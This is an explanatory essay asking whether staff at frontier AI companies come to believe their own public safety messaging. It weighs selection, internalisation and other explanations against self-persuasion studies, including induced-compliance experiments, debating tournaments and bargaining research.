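# Do Frontier AI Developers Come to Believe Their Own Public Safety Messaging?

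## What the question asks and what would answer it

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their public safety messaging is what they tell investors, regulators, recruits and the public about the risks of AI and how they handle those risks. Much of it is alarming. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that people who argue for a position sometimes come to believe it, an effect they call self-persuasion. It is hard to find out whether this has happened at AI companies, and whether it has changed how much risk their staff and leaders think they are running, because several other processes would produce the same beliefs.

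An example from October 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was about to sell shares to the public and had filed its prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted an unusual passage in which the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people held this concern even "within our organization". Existential risks are those of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

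A cynical reader will see the warnings in Anthropic's filing as salesmanship. Critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerously good, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). A lawyer may see only compliance, since any company that sells shares on Wall Street has to disclose what could go wrong, as Ortutay explained in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Anthropic gave 93 of its 335 pages to such risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, and the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists ten people at two outside law firms. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, suspected in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company was playing the danger down to sound as normal as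 possible. The people who wrote the warnings may also simply mean them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, Nolan noted. They may also mean the warnings now because they have been repeating them for years.

### Three claims in one message

People who argue about whether a company is "sincere" tend to conflate three claims. The danger claim is that AI could cause a catastrophe. The adequacy claim is that the company's safeguards are good enough. The comparative claim is that the world is safer if the company develops frontier AI than if it doesn't.

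Two of the three claims appear in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. It says that AI could be among the most "world-altering and potentially dangerous technologies" in human history, and that Anthropic builds it anyway as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The adequacy claim is harder to find. The closest statement is that each Claude model is the company's "best attempt" at one that is both safe and beneficial, and a best attempt can fall short. Anthropic came close to disowning the claim in its prospectus. Ortutay reported its warning that models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, and Nolan reported its warning that it may get worse at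 measuring how well its models are aligned with the goals their makers intended. Still, a company that releases a model makes the adequacy claim in practice, even if it has published warnings like these.

A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. An engineer may think that AI could kill everyone and that her employer's safeguards are poor, but stay because she expects competitors to do worse. Her colleague may regard talk of extinction as science fiction, so almost any safeguards will look adequate to him and the comparative claim will hardly matter. A third person may fear AI and trust the safeguards, but still believe that the company does harm on balance by making its rivals hurry. Accepting the danger claim also makes the adequacy claim harder to accept, since greater danger requires better safeguards.

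The public is mostly suspicious of the danger claim, which is odd, because that claim is the least reassuring to a company. The adequacy and comparative claims are more useful to a firm that wants to keep building. Proof that its staff sincerely fear AI would therefore not show whether they judge their own safeguards soundly. If years of messaging have made anyone underestimate a risk, it is more likely to have happened through the adequacy or comparative claim than the danger claim.

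A commenter under *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on an online discussion forum, found it worrying that people at so many different AI companies think their own company would do something better with its power than the company that would replace it. This comparative claim cannot be true of every company, since at least the people at the least responsible one must be mistaken. Their belief must come from something other than the facts.

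### Five explanations for a match

When a company's staff appear to believe what the company says, one possible reason is internalisation, meaning that they came to believe the claim because they or their organisation had been making it. Another is selection, in which believers join and doubters stay away or leave, but nobody changes their mind. Or the belief may have come before the message, as when founders start a company because of a worry and then publicise it. Anthropic's leaders give this last account of themselves. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been in the company's DNA from the start, as quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

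Staff may also have learned from evidence, in which case their beliefs match the public message because both are based on the facts. Or they may only be conforming outwardly, saying what the job calls for while thinking something else or having no particular view.

These explanations lead to different expectations about what people write in private, what they are willing to pay for, and how their views move.

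| Explanation | Private records | Costly acts | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internalisation | Agree with the message now; older ones show more doubt | People stake money or careers on the message, more readily after a long time spent making it | Belief follows the speaking and moves most in those who speak most |
| Selection | Agree with the message, including those from before the person was hired | Doubters turn down offers or resign | Individuals stay put; the average moves as people come and go |
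| Belief before the message | Agree with the message and are older than it | People paid for the belief before it was of any use to them | The message moves towards the belief |
| Learning from evidence | Show people arguing over particular findings | Acts follow findings, including ones that hurt the company | Belief moves up and down with the evidence, and informed outsiders move too |
| Outward conformity | Contradict the message or ignore it | People avoid paying anything for it | Statements change with the audience, or on leaving the job |

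Private records are good at exposing conformity, because an email that contradicts the press release is about as clear as this sort of evidence gets. If the email agrees with the press release, it shows only that the writer was not lying, which is compatible with every other row of the table unless the date helps rule some out.

Personal sacrifices have the same limit. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 over fears that AI could end humanity, and insisted that these fears were not a "marketing stunt". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's value. This is strong evidence that he believes the danger claim, but not of when or why he came to believe it. His departure also had a small selection effect, leaving one fewer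 person on staff who found the risk intolerable.

Anonymous statements can substitute for private records, though poorly. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement on pacing AI development. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 withheld their names, according to the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) keeps in *Pacing the Frontier*. Nearly a quarter were therefore willing to endorse the statement publicly, but not under their own names. Some may have feared their employers, and others may just dislike publicity.

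Speeches from different years are easy to collect, but it is hard to tell from them whether the speaker's beliefs have changed. *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), by the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, records that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and urged the US Senate that year to introduce federal licensing. By 2025 he was telling lawmakers that a requirement for government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Altman may have changed his mind about the danger or only about licensing, or he may have adapted his message to political changes in Washington.

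Amodei moved in the opposite direction, and he explains the change as learning from evidence. He wrote on his website that within a few months the evidence of AI's power and its risks had become "undeniable". His main example was what Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had revealed about the threat to cybersecurity. The natural way to test his explanation is to see whether people outside the company who saw the same evidence moved as far. But insiders see unreleased models and internal tests that outsiders do not, so a gap between the two groups could reflect better information. It could equally reflect motivated reasoning, the habit of weighing evidence in favour of the conclusion one wants. A person who has internalised a claim will usually have evidence to offer for it, and will sincerely report having learned.

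Surveys of experts are similarly ambiguous. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them.

### What hiring can do by itself

Selection can have large effects without any dishonesty or self-deception. Suppose candidates' estimates of the chance that a company's work ends in catastrophe are spread evenly from 0 to 20 percent, with an average of 10 percent. If only the quarter with estimates below 5 percent join, the staff average will be 2.5 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind.

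A second hypothetical company hires from the whole range. After a year of hearing and repeating the company's assurances, each employee's estimate has shrunk to a quarter of what it was, so estimates there also run evenly from 0 to 5 percent and average 2.5. A single survey of both companies at that point would give identical results, even though the first company's low estimates come entirely from selection and the second's entirely from internalisation.

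A second survey a year later would not be enough to show whether employees' beliefs had changed. If everyone at the first company with an estimate above 3 percent grew uneasy and quit, the average there would fall to 1.5 percent, again without anyone changing their mind. To distinguish departures from changes in belief, a researcher would have to follow the same individuals, including those who leave.

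The argument behind this example comes from *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, in which a company must either accept a 10 percent chance of destroying the world or lose 20 percent of its market share for certain. If the company cares only about money, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy, so it prefers the gamble, with an expected loss of 10 percent, to a sure loss of 20 percent. Employees who knew the true risk might well refuse. But people's estimates of the risk vary, and if the company hires only those whose estimates are low enough, they will all support the gamble in good faith. With the numbers above and a true risk of 10 percent, the average candidate's estimate is exactly right, but every employee's estimate is at most half the true figure.

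No manager has to intend this. The essay says competition and ordinary business practice could produce it, along with other mechanisms, such as separating teams that each know one piece of the bad news. It offers the list as an existence proof, without claiming to identify which mechanisms matter most in real companies, though Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that selective hiring there is "very real". The discussion under the essay also revealed a weakness in the argument. Selection can work through something as vague as "culture fit", so someone who believes in it can always dismiss a negative hiring study by saying the real mechanism is more indirect. The argument needs outside evidence, such as accounts from people who turned down a job and gave their reasons.

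The filter can also favor higher estimates. If only candidates with estimates above 15 percent joined, the staff average would be 17.5 percent. A company that recruits people for their fear of AI might resemble this, at least on the danger claim. Real companies probably apply several filters at once. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) mentions true believers, effective altruists (followers of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and people hoping to profit from the share sale.

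### The study nobody is known to have run

A researcher with unlimited access could separate most of these explanations. She would ask every applicant, before any offer, for a private estimate on each of the three claims. After hiring, she would assign messaging duties at random. Some recruits would write safety announcements, brief officials and speak to job candidates, while others with the same technical work would do none of that. A year later she would ask everyone again, including those who had left.

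The difference between applicants and recruits would measure selection in hiring. Suppose, with invented figures, that recruits' average answer was 2.5 percent when they started. A year later, the average was 2.3 percent among those without messaging duties and 1.5 percent among those with such duties. The 0.2-point fall in the first group would reflect influences on everyone, including new evidence and office atmosphere. The additional 0.8-point fall in the second group would be the effect of delivering the message. If people gave different answers under their own names than in private, the gap would measure conformity.

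As far as is known, no AI company has allowed such a study. A company might refuse because it would have to let chance decide who speaks for it, and because the study would create a record of what its staff thought of its safeguards, which opposing lawyers could use against it. Even a willing company could not include its founders, whose beliefs matter most, because nobody can randomly assign their public roles and there are too few of them for statistical analysis. Recruits without messaging duties would also hear the message from colleagues, so the comparison would understate its effect.

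The closest study under way is an anonymous survey by AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, and it is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover awareness of problems worth raising, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosing them. AIWI does not ask what people believed before they were hired. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI has said it will not compare companies. These promises are sensible when employees are nervous, but they prevent most of the comparisons that the ideal study depends on.

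That leaves weaker evidence. Psychologists have run the randomised part of the experiment, mostly on students and with little at stake. In older industries, lawsuits and accident inquiries have made private files public, so historians can compare what engineers and executives wrote to each other with what they told the public, and sometimes with what they did with their own money. For AI companies, there are court documents, essays that people published before they were hired, resignations, forfeited shares, and successive versions of the same safety policy. Each of these sources can rule out an explanation or two in a particular case, but none has a control group.

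The public record is also very uneven. It is extensive for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose staff write, sign statements, quit and testify in public. There is little on Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developers, so any conclusion about what people there believe has to rely heavily on evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic.

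## Speaking against one's own view: the induced-compliance experiments

In an induced-compliance experiment, researchers lead people to say or write something they do not believe, then check whether they believe it more afterward. The closest counterpart at an AI company is an employee who doubts the safeguards and has to write a statement calling them adequate.

### Lying for a dollar

Festinger and Carlsmith reported the classic version in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). They recruited 71 male students at Stanford University for a study of "Measures of Performance" and gave each one an hour of tasks designed to bore him. For the first half hour, he used one hand to put 12 spools onto a tray, empty it and fill it again. For the second, he turned 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter sat nearby with a stopwatch and took notes so that the student would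 think these tasks were the real experiment.

The experimenter then falsely said he was comparing students who knew nothing about the tasks beforehand with students who had just heard from a hired assistant that they were fun. The control group heard this, waited four minutes and went to an interview. With everyone else, the experimenter became hesitant and embarrassed, and said that his assistant had cancelled and the next participant was already waiting. He offered some students one dollar, and others twenty dollars (worth more than $200 today), to fill in for the assistant and be on call in future.

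The "next participant" was an undergraduate who worked for the researchers. After the student praised the tasks, she replied that a friend had found them boring and advised her to get out of the experiment. Most of the students assured her that it was very interesting. Each student then saw an interviewer who did not know what he had been through and appeared to be running a separate survey for the psychology department, so he had little reason to keep up the lie. He rated how enjoyable the tasks were, from −5 for extremely dull to +5 for extremely interesting.

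The control group's average rating was −0.45. Students who lied for twenty dollars averaged −0.05, which is not reliably different. Those who lied for one dollar averaged +1.35, which is reliably higher than both other groups.

Festinger predicted that the smaller payment would have the larger effect. Many psychologists at the time would have expected the opposite, as Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues explain in the textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance*. Festinger based his prediction on his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that people are supposed to feel when their acts and beliefs conflict. A student who found the pegs boring but told someone they were fun cannot take back his words. He can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the pegs weren't so bad. But a good reason for having lied also relieves it, and twenty dollars is a better reason than one dollar.

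According to Festinger and Carlsmith, the discomfort depends on the ratio D / (D + C), where D is the total weight of the thoughts that clash with what the person said and C is the total weight of those that fit with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the memory of boredom has a weight of 4, one dollar a weight of 1 and twenty dollars a weight of 12. The ratio is then 4/5, or 0.8, for the student paid one dollar and 4/16, or 0.25, for the student paid twenty. The pressure to change one's mind should therefore be greatest when the payment is just enough to get the person to lie.

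The result is less secure than its fame suggests. Each group had only 20 students after Festinger and Carlsmith discarded 11 of the original 71. Some of the 11 were suspicious, others refused the job or told the woman the truth, and one demanded her phone number so he could explain later. Seven of the 11 came from the one-dollar group, and four of those seven had refused to lie or tried to undo the lie. Dropping people who resist lying for a dollar may leave people who are easier to persuade. A company's hiring can produce the same kind of selection effect.

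### Other ways to explain it

Five years earlier, Irving Janis and Bert King had asked people to improvise speeches for positions they disagreed with. These speakers moved further towards the position than people who only listened, according to Festinger and Carlsmith's summary. They also moved further than people who read out a prepared speech and concentrated on their delivery. Janis and King thought the speakers had convinced themselves by rehearsing the case and thinking up new arguments. On this account, speakers can move towards a position without lying or feeling the discomfort of lying.

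Festinger and Carlsmith saw that this could explain their result if the one-dollar students had tried harder. They had secretly recorded the conversations with the woman, and two raters who did not know what anyone had earned scored how strongly and persuasively each student had spoken. The twenty-dollar students scored slightly higher on every measure. Extra effort therefore could not explain why the one-dollar students changed more, though arguing may still have had some effect on both groups.

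Daryl Bem offered another explanation in the 1960s, self-perception theory. He suggested that people often work out their own attitudes as an observer would, from what they did and the circumstances. An observer who sees a student praise a task for one dollar will guess that he liked it. If the student got twenty dollars, the observer will guess that he did it for the money. In Bem's account, the student draws the same conclusions about himself, without any inner conflict.

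These theories imply that different people in a company are at risk of coming to believe its messaging. If dissonance is the cause, they are people who feel uneasy about a statement and have no good excuse for making it. If Bem is right, they are people whose views were vague to begin with. If Janis and King are right, anyone who has to come up with the arguments is at risk, including well-paid staff following orders.

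### The 2024 replication

By the late 1960s, many researchers were varying people's freedom to refuse instead of the payment. An order, like a large payment, gives people an excuse for what they wrote, so dissonance theory predicts that they will change their minds less when they have no choice.

In a well-regarded experiment published in 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper recruited 30 students who opposed a ban on alcohol on campus. Ten were reminded that they could decline and then wrote in favour of the ban, ten were told to write in favour of it, and ten freely wrote against it. Attitudes shifted most in the first group. Psychologists often express the difference between groups as d, which is the difference between their averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A typical d in social psychology is between 0.3 and 0.4, and Croyle and Cooper's was an implausibly large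 2.4.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports an improved version of this experiment with far more people. A journal approved the design and analysis plan before the researchers collected any data. Teams at 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students, and the main analysis covered 3,822 of them. Most of those excluded would soon leave their university or had guessed the purpose of the study.

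At most laboratories, the students read that their university was considering a substantial increase in tuition fees. A committee supposedly had enough arguments against the increase, wanted arguments for it, and would base its decision on what students wrote. In the high-choice group, the experimenter reminded students that taking part was "completely up to you", and they signed a form to confirm that they understood. In the low-choice group, the experimenter told them to begin. A third group, also free to decline, wrote a neutral essay about other subjects for future committees to look into. Everyone had at most five minutes.

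Immediately afterwards, the students rated their agreement with a fee increase on a scale from 1 to 9. Students at 37 of the laboratories had answered the same question at least a week earlier, so the researchers could measure how much each student's agreement had changed.

| Group | Felt free to decline (1–9) | Support before | Support after | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the increase, high choice | 6.50 | 1.60 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
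| For the increase, low choice | 4.44 | 1.66 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Neutral essay, high choice | 6.91 | 1.62 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The last column covers only students who answered both times, so it does not always match the difference between the two columns before it.

Freedom to refuse made no reliable difference. The high-choice and low-choice groups differed by a d of −0.03 in final attitudes and 0.02 in attitude change, and the margins of error make a benefit of choice above about 0.1 unlikely. Writing in favour of the increase did affect attitudes. The high-choice group differed from the neutral group by a d of 0.26 in final attitudes and 0.31 in attitude change. These results changed little when Vaidis and colleagues excluded students who had ignored the instructions, or when they averaged four questions about fees instead of using one. The effects also did not differ significantly between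 laboratories.

The effect is real but small. The students who wrote for the increase moved by a full point, but the neutral group moved by almost half a point, so the essay accounts for only about half a point on a nine-point scale. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random student from the high-choice group would be more favourable than a random student from the neutral group about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the essay had no effect. The students who wrote for the increase still averaged only 2.6, far below the midpoint of 5, so they had become only slightly less opposed to higher fees.

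It is unclear which theory this supports. The students who argued for higher fees reported more discomfort and inner conflict than the neutral group, which fits dissonance theory and is hard to reconcile with Bem's. In the Association for Psychological Science's report *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says the effect of the essay "tends to support the core hypothesis" of dissonance theory. But among students in the high-choice group, those who felt worse were less favourable to the fee increase, and Vaidis and colleagues found no sign that discomfort had caused the change in attitude. This is hard to interpret because students reported their feelings after their attitudes, when changing their minds might already have relieved the discomfort.

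Janis and King's explanation fits the main results more simply, since thinking up arguments should work equally well whether or not people are ordered to do it. Vaidis and colleagues accept that they cannot rule it out. To test it, they would have needed another group that read arguments for the increase without writing any.

### The dispute over the replication

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, psychologists who study dissonance, objected that the low-choice group had not really lacked choice. Its average choice rating of 4.44 is near the middle of the scale, so these students may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too. In their reply, *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) agreed that the rating was higher than in most earlier work. But they also found nine earlier studies in which the low-choice group had felt even freer and the researchers had still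 interpreted the results as support for the theory.

Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data by how free the students said they had felt, regardless of which group they were in. Students who argued for the increase shifted towards it only if they reported high freedom. This result is suggestive, but the comparison loses the advantage of random assignment. As Sleegers and colleagues pointed out, a student who strongly opposes higher fees may both feel pushed into writing the essay and be difficult to persuade. That would produce the same pattern even if feeling free had no effect on students' attitudes.

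The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that students may have blamed their discomfort on the pandemic, that the essays may have been too long, and that an unrelated task at the start may have made the fee question feel less important. Sleegers and colleagues answered that the pandemic should then have eliminated the effect of the essay as well. They added that people have almost always just been doing something else, so an effect that a short unrelated task can eliminate would rarely appear in everyday life.

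The preprint *Was this Registered Report pilot tested?* raises another objection, that the researchers mention no trial run before 39 laboratories adopted the procedure. Vaidis and colleagues tested 15 possible essay topics in advance, but they do not describe a rehearsal of the whole experiment. A rehearsal would have been sensible, but the reminder clearly worked as intended, since it raised students' sense of freedom by about two points.

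The older evidence is not strong enough to outweigh the replication. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 induced-compliance studies that used essays and varied how much choice participants had, and found an average of about 17 people per condition. None of the earlier researchers had registered their plans in advance. A simple comparison needs 86 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of typical size, and the replication was the only study on the list with that many. Since so many small studies reported positive results, others with negative results probably went unpublished.

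In 2025 the Harmon-Joneses and three colleagues continued the argument in *Valid replications require valid methods*, a paper on laboratory methods. *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods—And Originals Don't?*, a post on the blog Replication Index, objected that if small differences in procedure can erase an effect, the original experiments should often have failed too, yet the published ones nearly always succeeded. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a plan to use the replication data to test whether the effect is stronger in individualistic countries, but its abstract still has blanks for the results. Buttlar and colleagues, who include Vaidis, think the theory may survive even if this way of testing it fails. They recommend large preregistered experiments that measure discomfort directly and do not rely on choice.

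### The employee who drafts the safety statement

The replication suggests that an engineer who doubts her company's safeguards would do little to protect her judgement by reminding herself that her manager told her to write a statement defending them, since students who wrote on instruction shifted as far as those who could refuse. Her salary might protect her, if Festinger and Carlsmith were right that larger payments reduce attitude change, but Vaidis and colleagues did not vary payment. It is also unclear whether she would see her salary as payment for this particular statement, as a student would see twenty dollars for a two-minute lie.

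Whether an employee composes the text or only reads it out probably matters more. If Janis and King's finding holds, a drafter who has to find reasons why the safeguards are adequate is more likely to come to believe they are than a spokesperson who reads out the finished statement. A spokesperson who takes questions has to improvise, which puts her in much the same position as the drafter.

Some of the resulting change could be reasonable. A student who spends five minutes on the case for higher fees may think of a good argument he had not considered, and an engineer may discover while drafting that a safeguard is better than she had thought. But the students were told to list arguments for one side only. An engineer who searches only for evidence that the safeguards work will tend to find it, and may then mistake what she found for a balanced assessment. Psychologists have studied this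 problem more directly in experiments that assign people a side to argue.

A shift as small as the one in the replication could matter to someone already close to deciding that a model was safe enough to release, but it would not make a firm sceptic confident. Whether the shift would last until such a decision is unknown, because the students gave their ratings within minutes of writing. Company staff may repeat a message for years, and the effect might build up or fade after each occasion.

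The subject matter was also very different. The researchers chose tuition fees partly because they matter to students, but fees are minor compared with a catastrophe. When students rated whether fees should rise, they expressed a policy preference. Judging whether safeguards are adequate requires estimating how likely they are to fail. The students never had to estimate a risk, so the experiments cannot show how far writing a safety statement would move such an estimate.

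The most serious difference is that many AI company staff already agree with what they write. Someone who sincerely fears AI feels no conflict when drafting a warning about catastrophe, so dissonance theory and the replication have little bearing on her case. The effect to look for is whether writing the warning strengthens the view she already had. Croyle and Cooper's third group had argued for its own side, but Vaidis and colleagues deliberately avoided this effect by using a neutral essay instead, because earlier research suggested that writing in support of one's own attitude can strengthen it. Their results therefore apply best to staff who privately doubt the claim they are defending, which at an AI company is more likely to be the adequacy claim than the danger claim.

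## Being assigned a side to argue: debaters, litigants and paid persuaders

Several experiments resemble a company judging its own safeguards more closely than the tuition-fee essays do. Researchers assign people a side to argue, usually at random, and then ask them to estimate something that has a right answer, often paying them for accuracy. The two sides end up with different beliefs, and because participants do not choose their side, this cannot be because they picked the one they already agreed with.

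### The debating competitions

In competitive debating, organisers randomly assign speakers to argue for or against a motion. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, used this random assignment as a natural experiment at four international tournaments, two in person in 2019 and two online during the pandemic. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and had debated for more than two years on average.

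The debaters answered questions at the start of the tournament, before they knew any of the motions. In each round, the organisers announced the motion, and teams had 15 minutes to prepare without doing any research. The debaters then filled in a survey, debated for an hour, and filled in a second survey before the judges announced the ranking.

The surveys first measured how strongly debaters believed factual claims that would help one side. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, for example, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35 percent of British respondents to a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages in the EU's border-free zone. Second, they estimated the probability that the side proposing the motion would win at least half of the debates in the other rooms, which kept their own skill out of the estimate. Third, they divided up to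 ten euros between a neutral charity and one with a stake in the motion.

The researchers rewarded accuracy on the first two measures. A debater's chance of winning a prize was 1 − (R − r)², where r is the probability she gave and R is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Someone who thinks a statement is 60 percent likely has a 76 percent chance of winning if she reports 60 percent, and a 75 percent chance if she reports 70 percent. Reporting her true belief gives her the best chance of the prize, but a moderate exaggeration reduces that chance only slightly.

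At the start of the tournament, debaters who would later propose a motion and those who would oppose it held the same factual beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, the two groups' beliefs differed.

| Measure | Gap between the sides before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (0–100) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the case (0–100), online tournaments only | 6.9 | 7.9 |
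| Donations (nine steps) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The online judges, who had no side, answered the same factual questions, and their answers fell about midway between those of the two groups. Each group had therefore moved by roughly half the gap, or three to four points.

The evidence on donations is weaker. An earlier version of the paper, *Self-Persuasion* (2019), covered the first two tournaments and reported that debaters gave more to charities on their side. Across all four tournaments, the difference before the debate was too small to distinguish from zero. Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that online debaters rushed this question, which was the last and most complicated. After the debate, the difference was reliable but only a fifth of a step.

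### What an hour of debate and ten times the money changed

None of the three gaps between the two sides changed reliably after they had heard each other's arguments. The study had a 79 percent chance of detecting a halving of the gap in factual beliefs, so it could easily have missed a smaller change. The debaters did take in the opposing case, since the average number of arguments they could name for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. At the end of the online tournaments' preliminary rounds, when most of the debates were a day old, the effect on factual beliefs was still 80 percent of its post-debate size.

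Bargaining may work differently from debating. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had students negotiate a wage as union or management, and found that their views of a fair outcome were less biased after bargaining than before. Unlike debaters, negotiators have to find terms the other side will accept.

At the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues set the prize for accuracy at either 5 or 50 euros. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the smaller prize and 8.1 with the larger, while the gap in confidence was 9.0 points with the smaller prize and 5.0 with the larger. Neither difference was statistically reliable, though the second is large enough that the larger prize may have narrowed the confidence gap. The tenfold increase in the prize also gave debaters only a small incentive to correct their bias. Even when the prize was 50 euros, that bias cost them only about two euros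 in expected winnings compared with the judges' answers.

The gap in factual beliefs was 10 points among the less experienced half of the debaters and 4 points among the more experienced half, but the gap in confidence was about the same in both. When asked to predict the gaps, the judges guessed 10.5 points for factual beliefs at the online tournaments, where the actual gap was 7.8, and their guess for confidence was within a point of the actual gap.

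People seem to persuade themselves partly by looking harder for arguments on their own side. Debaters came up with almost one more argument for their side than for the other, and Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44 percent of the shift in confidence but only 14 percent of the shift in factual beliefs. This gives some support to Janis and King's idea that speakers are convinced by the arguments they think up.

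The average effect across the three measures was 0.18 standard deviations, about a fifth of the average in seven earlier studies of laboratory participants and online workers. The earlier average may be higher because researchers picked topics that divide people and because studies that found nothing went unpublished. The smaller effect on donations also lowers the 0.18 average. The effects on factual beliefs and confidence were 0.26 and 0.23, close to the effect of writing an essay in the induced-compliance replication. However, the debating figures compare two groups that moved in opposite directions, while the replication compared essay writers with a neutral group. The debating effect was more than three times the average for a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, and close to zero for some other motions.

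### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers argued in 2011 that people evolved the capacity to deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others. A person who believes a falsehood doesn't show the nervous tics and other signs of disbelief that can give a liar away. If von Hippel and Trivers are right, people's beliefs should drift towards a claim once they stand to gain from persuading someone of it, and the drift should make them more convincing.

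Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and self-deception*, tested both predictions. Participants took an intelligence test, and some then learned that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well. A control group did not yet know about this. Everyone then privately estimated the chance that they were among the two best performers in a randomly chosen group, under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers. Those who expected to persuade someone gave estimates about six percentage points higher. Because they had already finished the test, the prospect of persuading must have changed how well they thought they had done.

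The researchers also gave participants partly random feedback, which raised some people's confidence by luck. Those people were more persuasive when they met their audience face to face. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern and an intermediate step, in which people who expected to persuade others gathered information about their own performance, when they could, in ways likely to bring good news. Their overconfidence was slight, about two thirds of a correct answer on a scale that ran to 31.

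Being paid to recommend something can also change what people do with their own money. In a 2017 experiment by Chen and Gesche, which Schwardmann and colleagues include in their review, some participants received a commission for recommending a particular investment. Those participants were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves than participants without a commission. The experiment had only 99 participants, so the true figure could be quite different.

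The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer the main alternative to von Hippel and Trivers's theory. They think people reason mainly to produce arguments for others, and persuade themselves as a by-product. The intelligence-test experiment fits von Hippel and Trivers's theory slightly better, because Schwardmann and van der Weele measured confidence before participants had made their case to anyone, although some may have begun rehearsing it mentally.

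The debating data are inconclusive. Speakers whose beliefs at the start of the tournament matched their assigned side scored slightly higher, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Judges also know that debaters did not choose their sides, so a debater has less to gain from seeming sincere than a salesman does. Even a clear result would show only that self-deception helps people persuade, not that it evolved for that purpose.

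### Plaintiffs and defendants

Lawyers and their clients also have to predict an outcome while arguing for one side. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues studied this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Autor (2006) describes the procedure in the lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. They predicted how much a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for coming within $5,000. They then had half an hour to negotiate a settlement. Each paid legal fees for every five minutes without a deal, and if they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

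Half the pairs learned who was plaintiff and who was defendant before they read the testimony. The other half learned only after they had read it and made their predictions. The gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's predictions was about $25,500 wider in the pairs who knew their roles first. That is not very surprising, because people can't be biased by a role they don't yet have. More interestingly, the pairs who learned their roles later went on to settle more often. The estimates they made before they had a stake in the case seem to have lasted through half an hour of bargaining.

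Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and again found fewer settlements among pairs who learned their roles before reading the evidence. But the effect was much smaller, and one of their statistical analyses favoured no effect. They nevertheless called the replication successful. They also found that the difference in settlements came entirely from participants giving more weight to the legal arguments on their own side. The order in which people learn their role and read the evidence probably does matter, but less than the original experiment suggested.

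Law students can become biased toward the side they are assigned, even though law schools teach them to see both sides. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) had 391 students at two leading American law schools act out a Supreme Court argument about insider trading. Half of those representing the government predicted that it would win, compared with a fifth of those representing the defendant and 40 percent of those playing judges. In most classes, students had received their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier.

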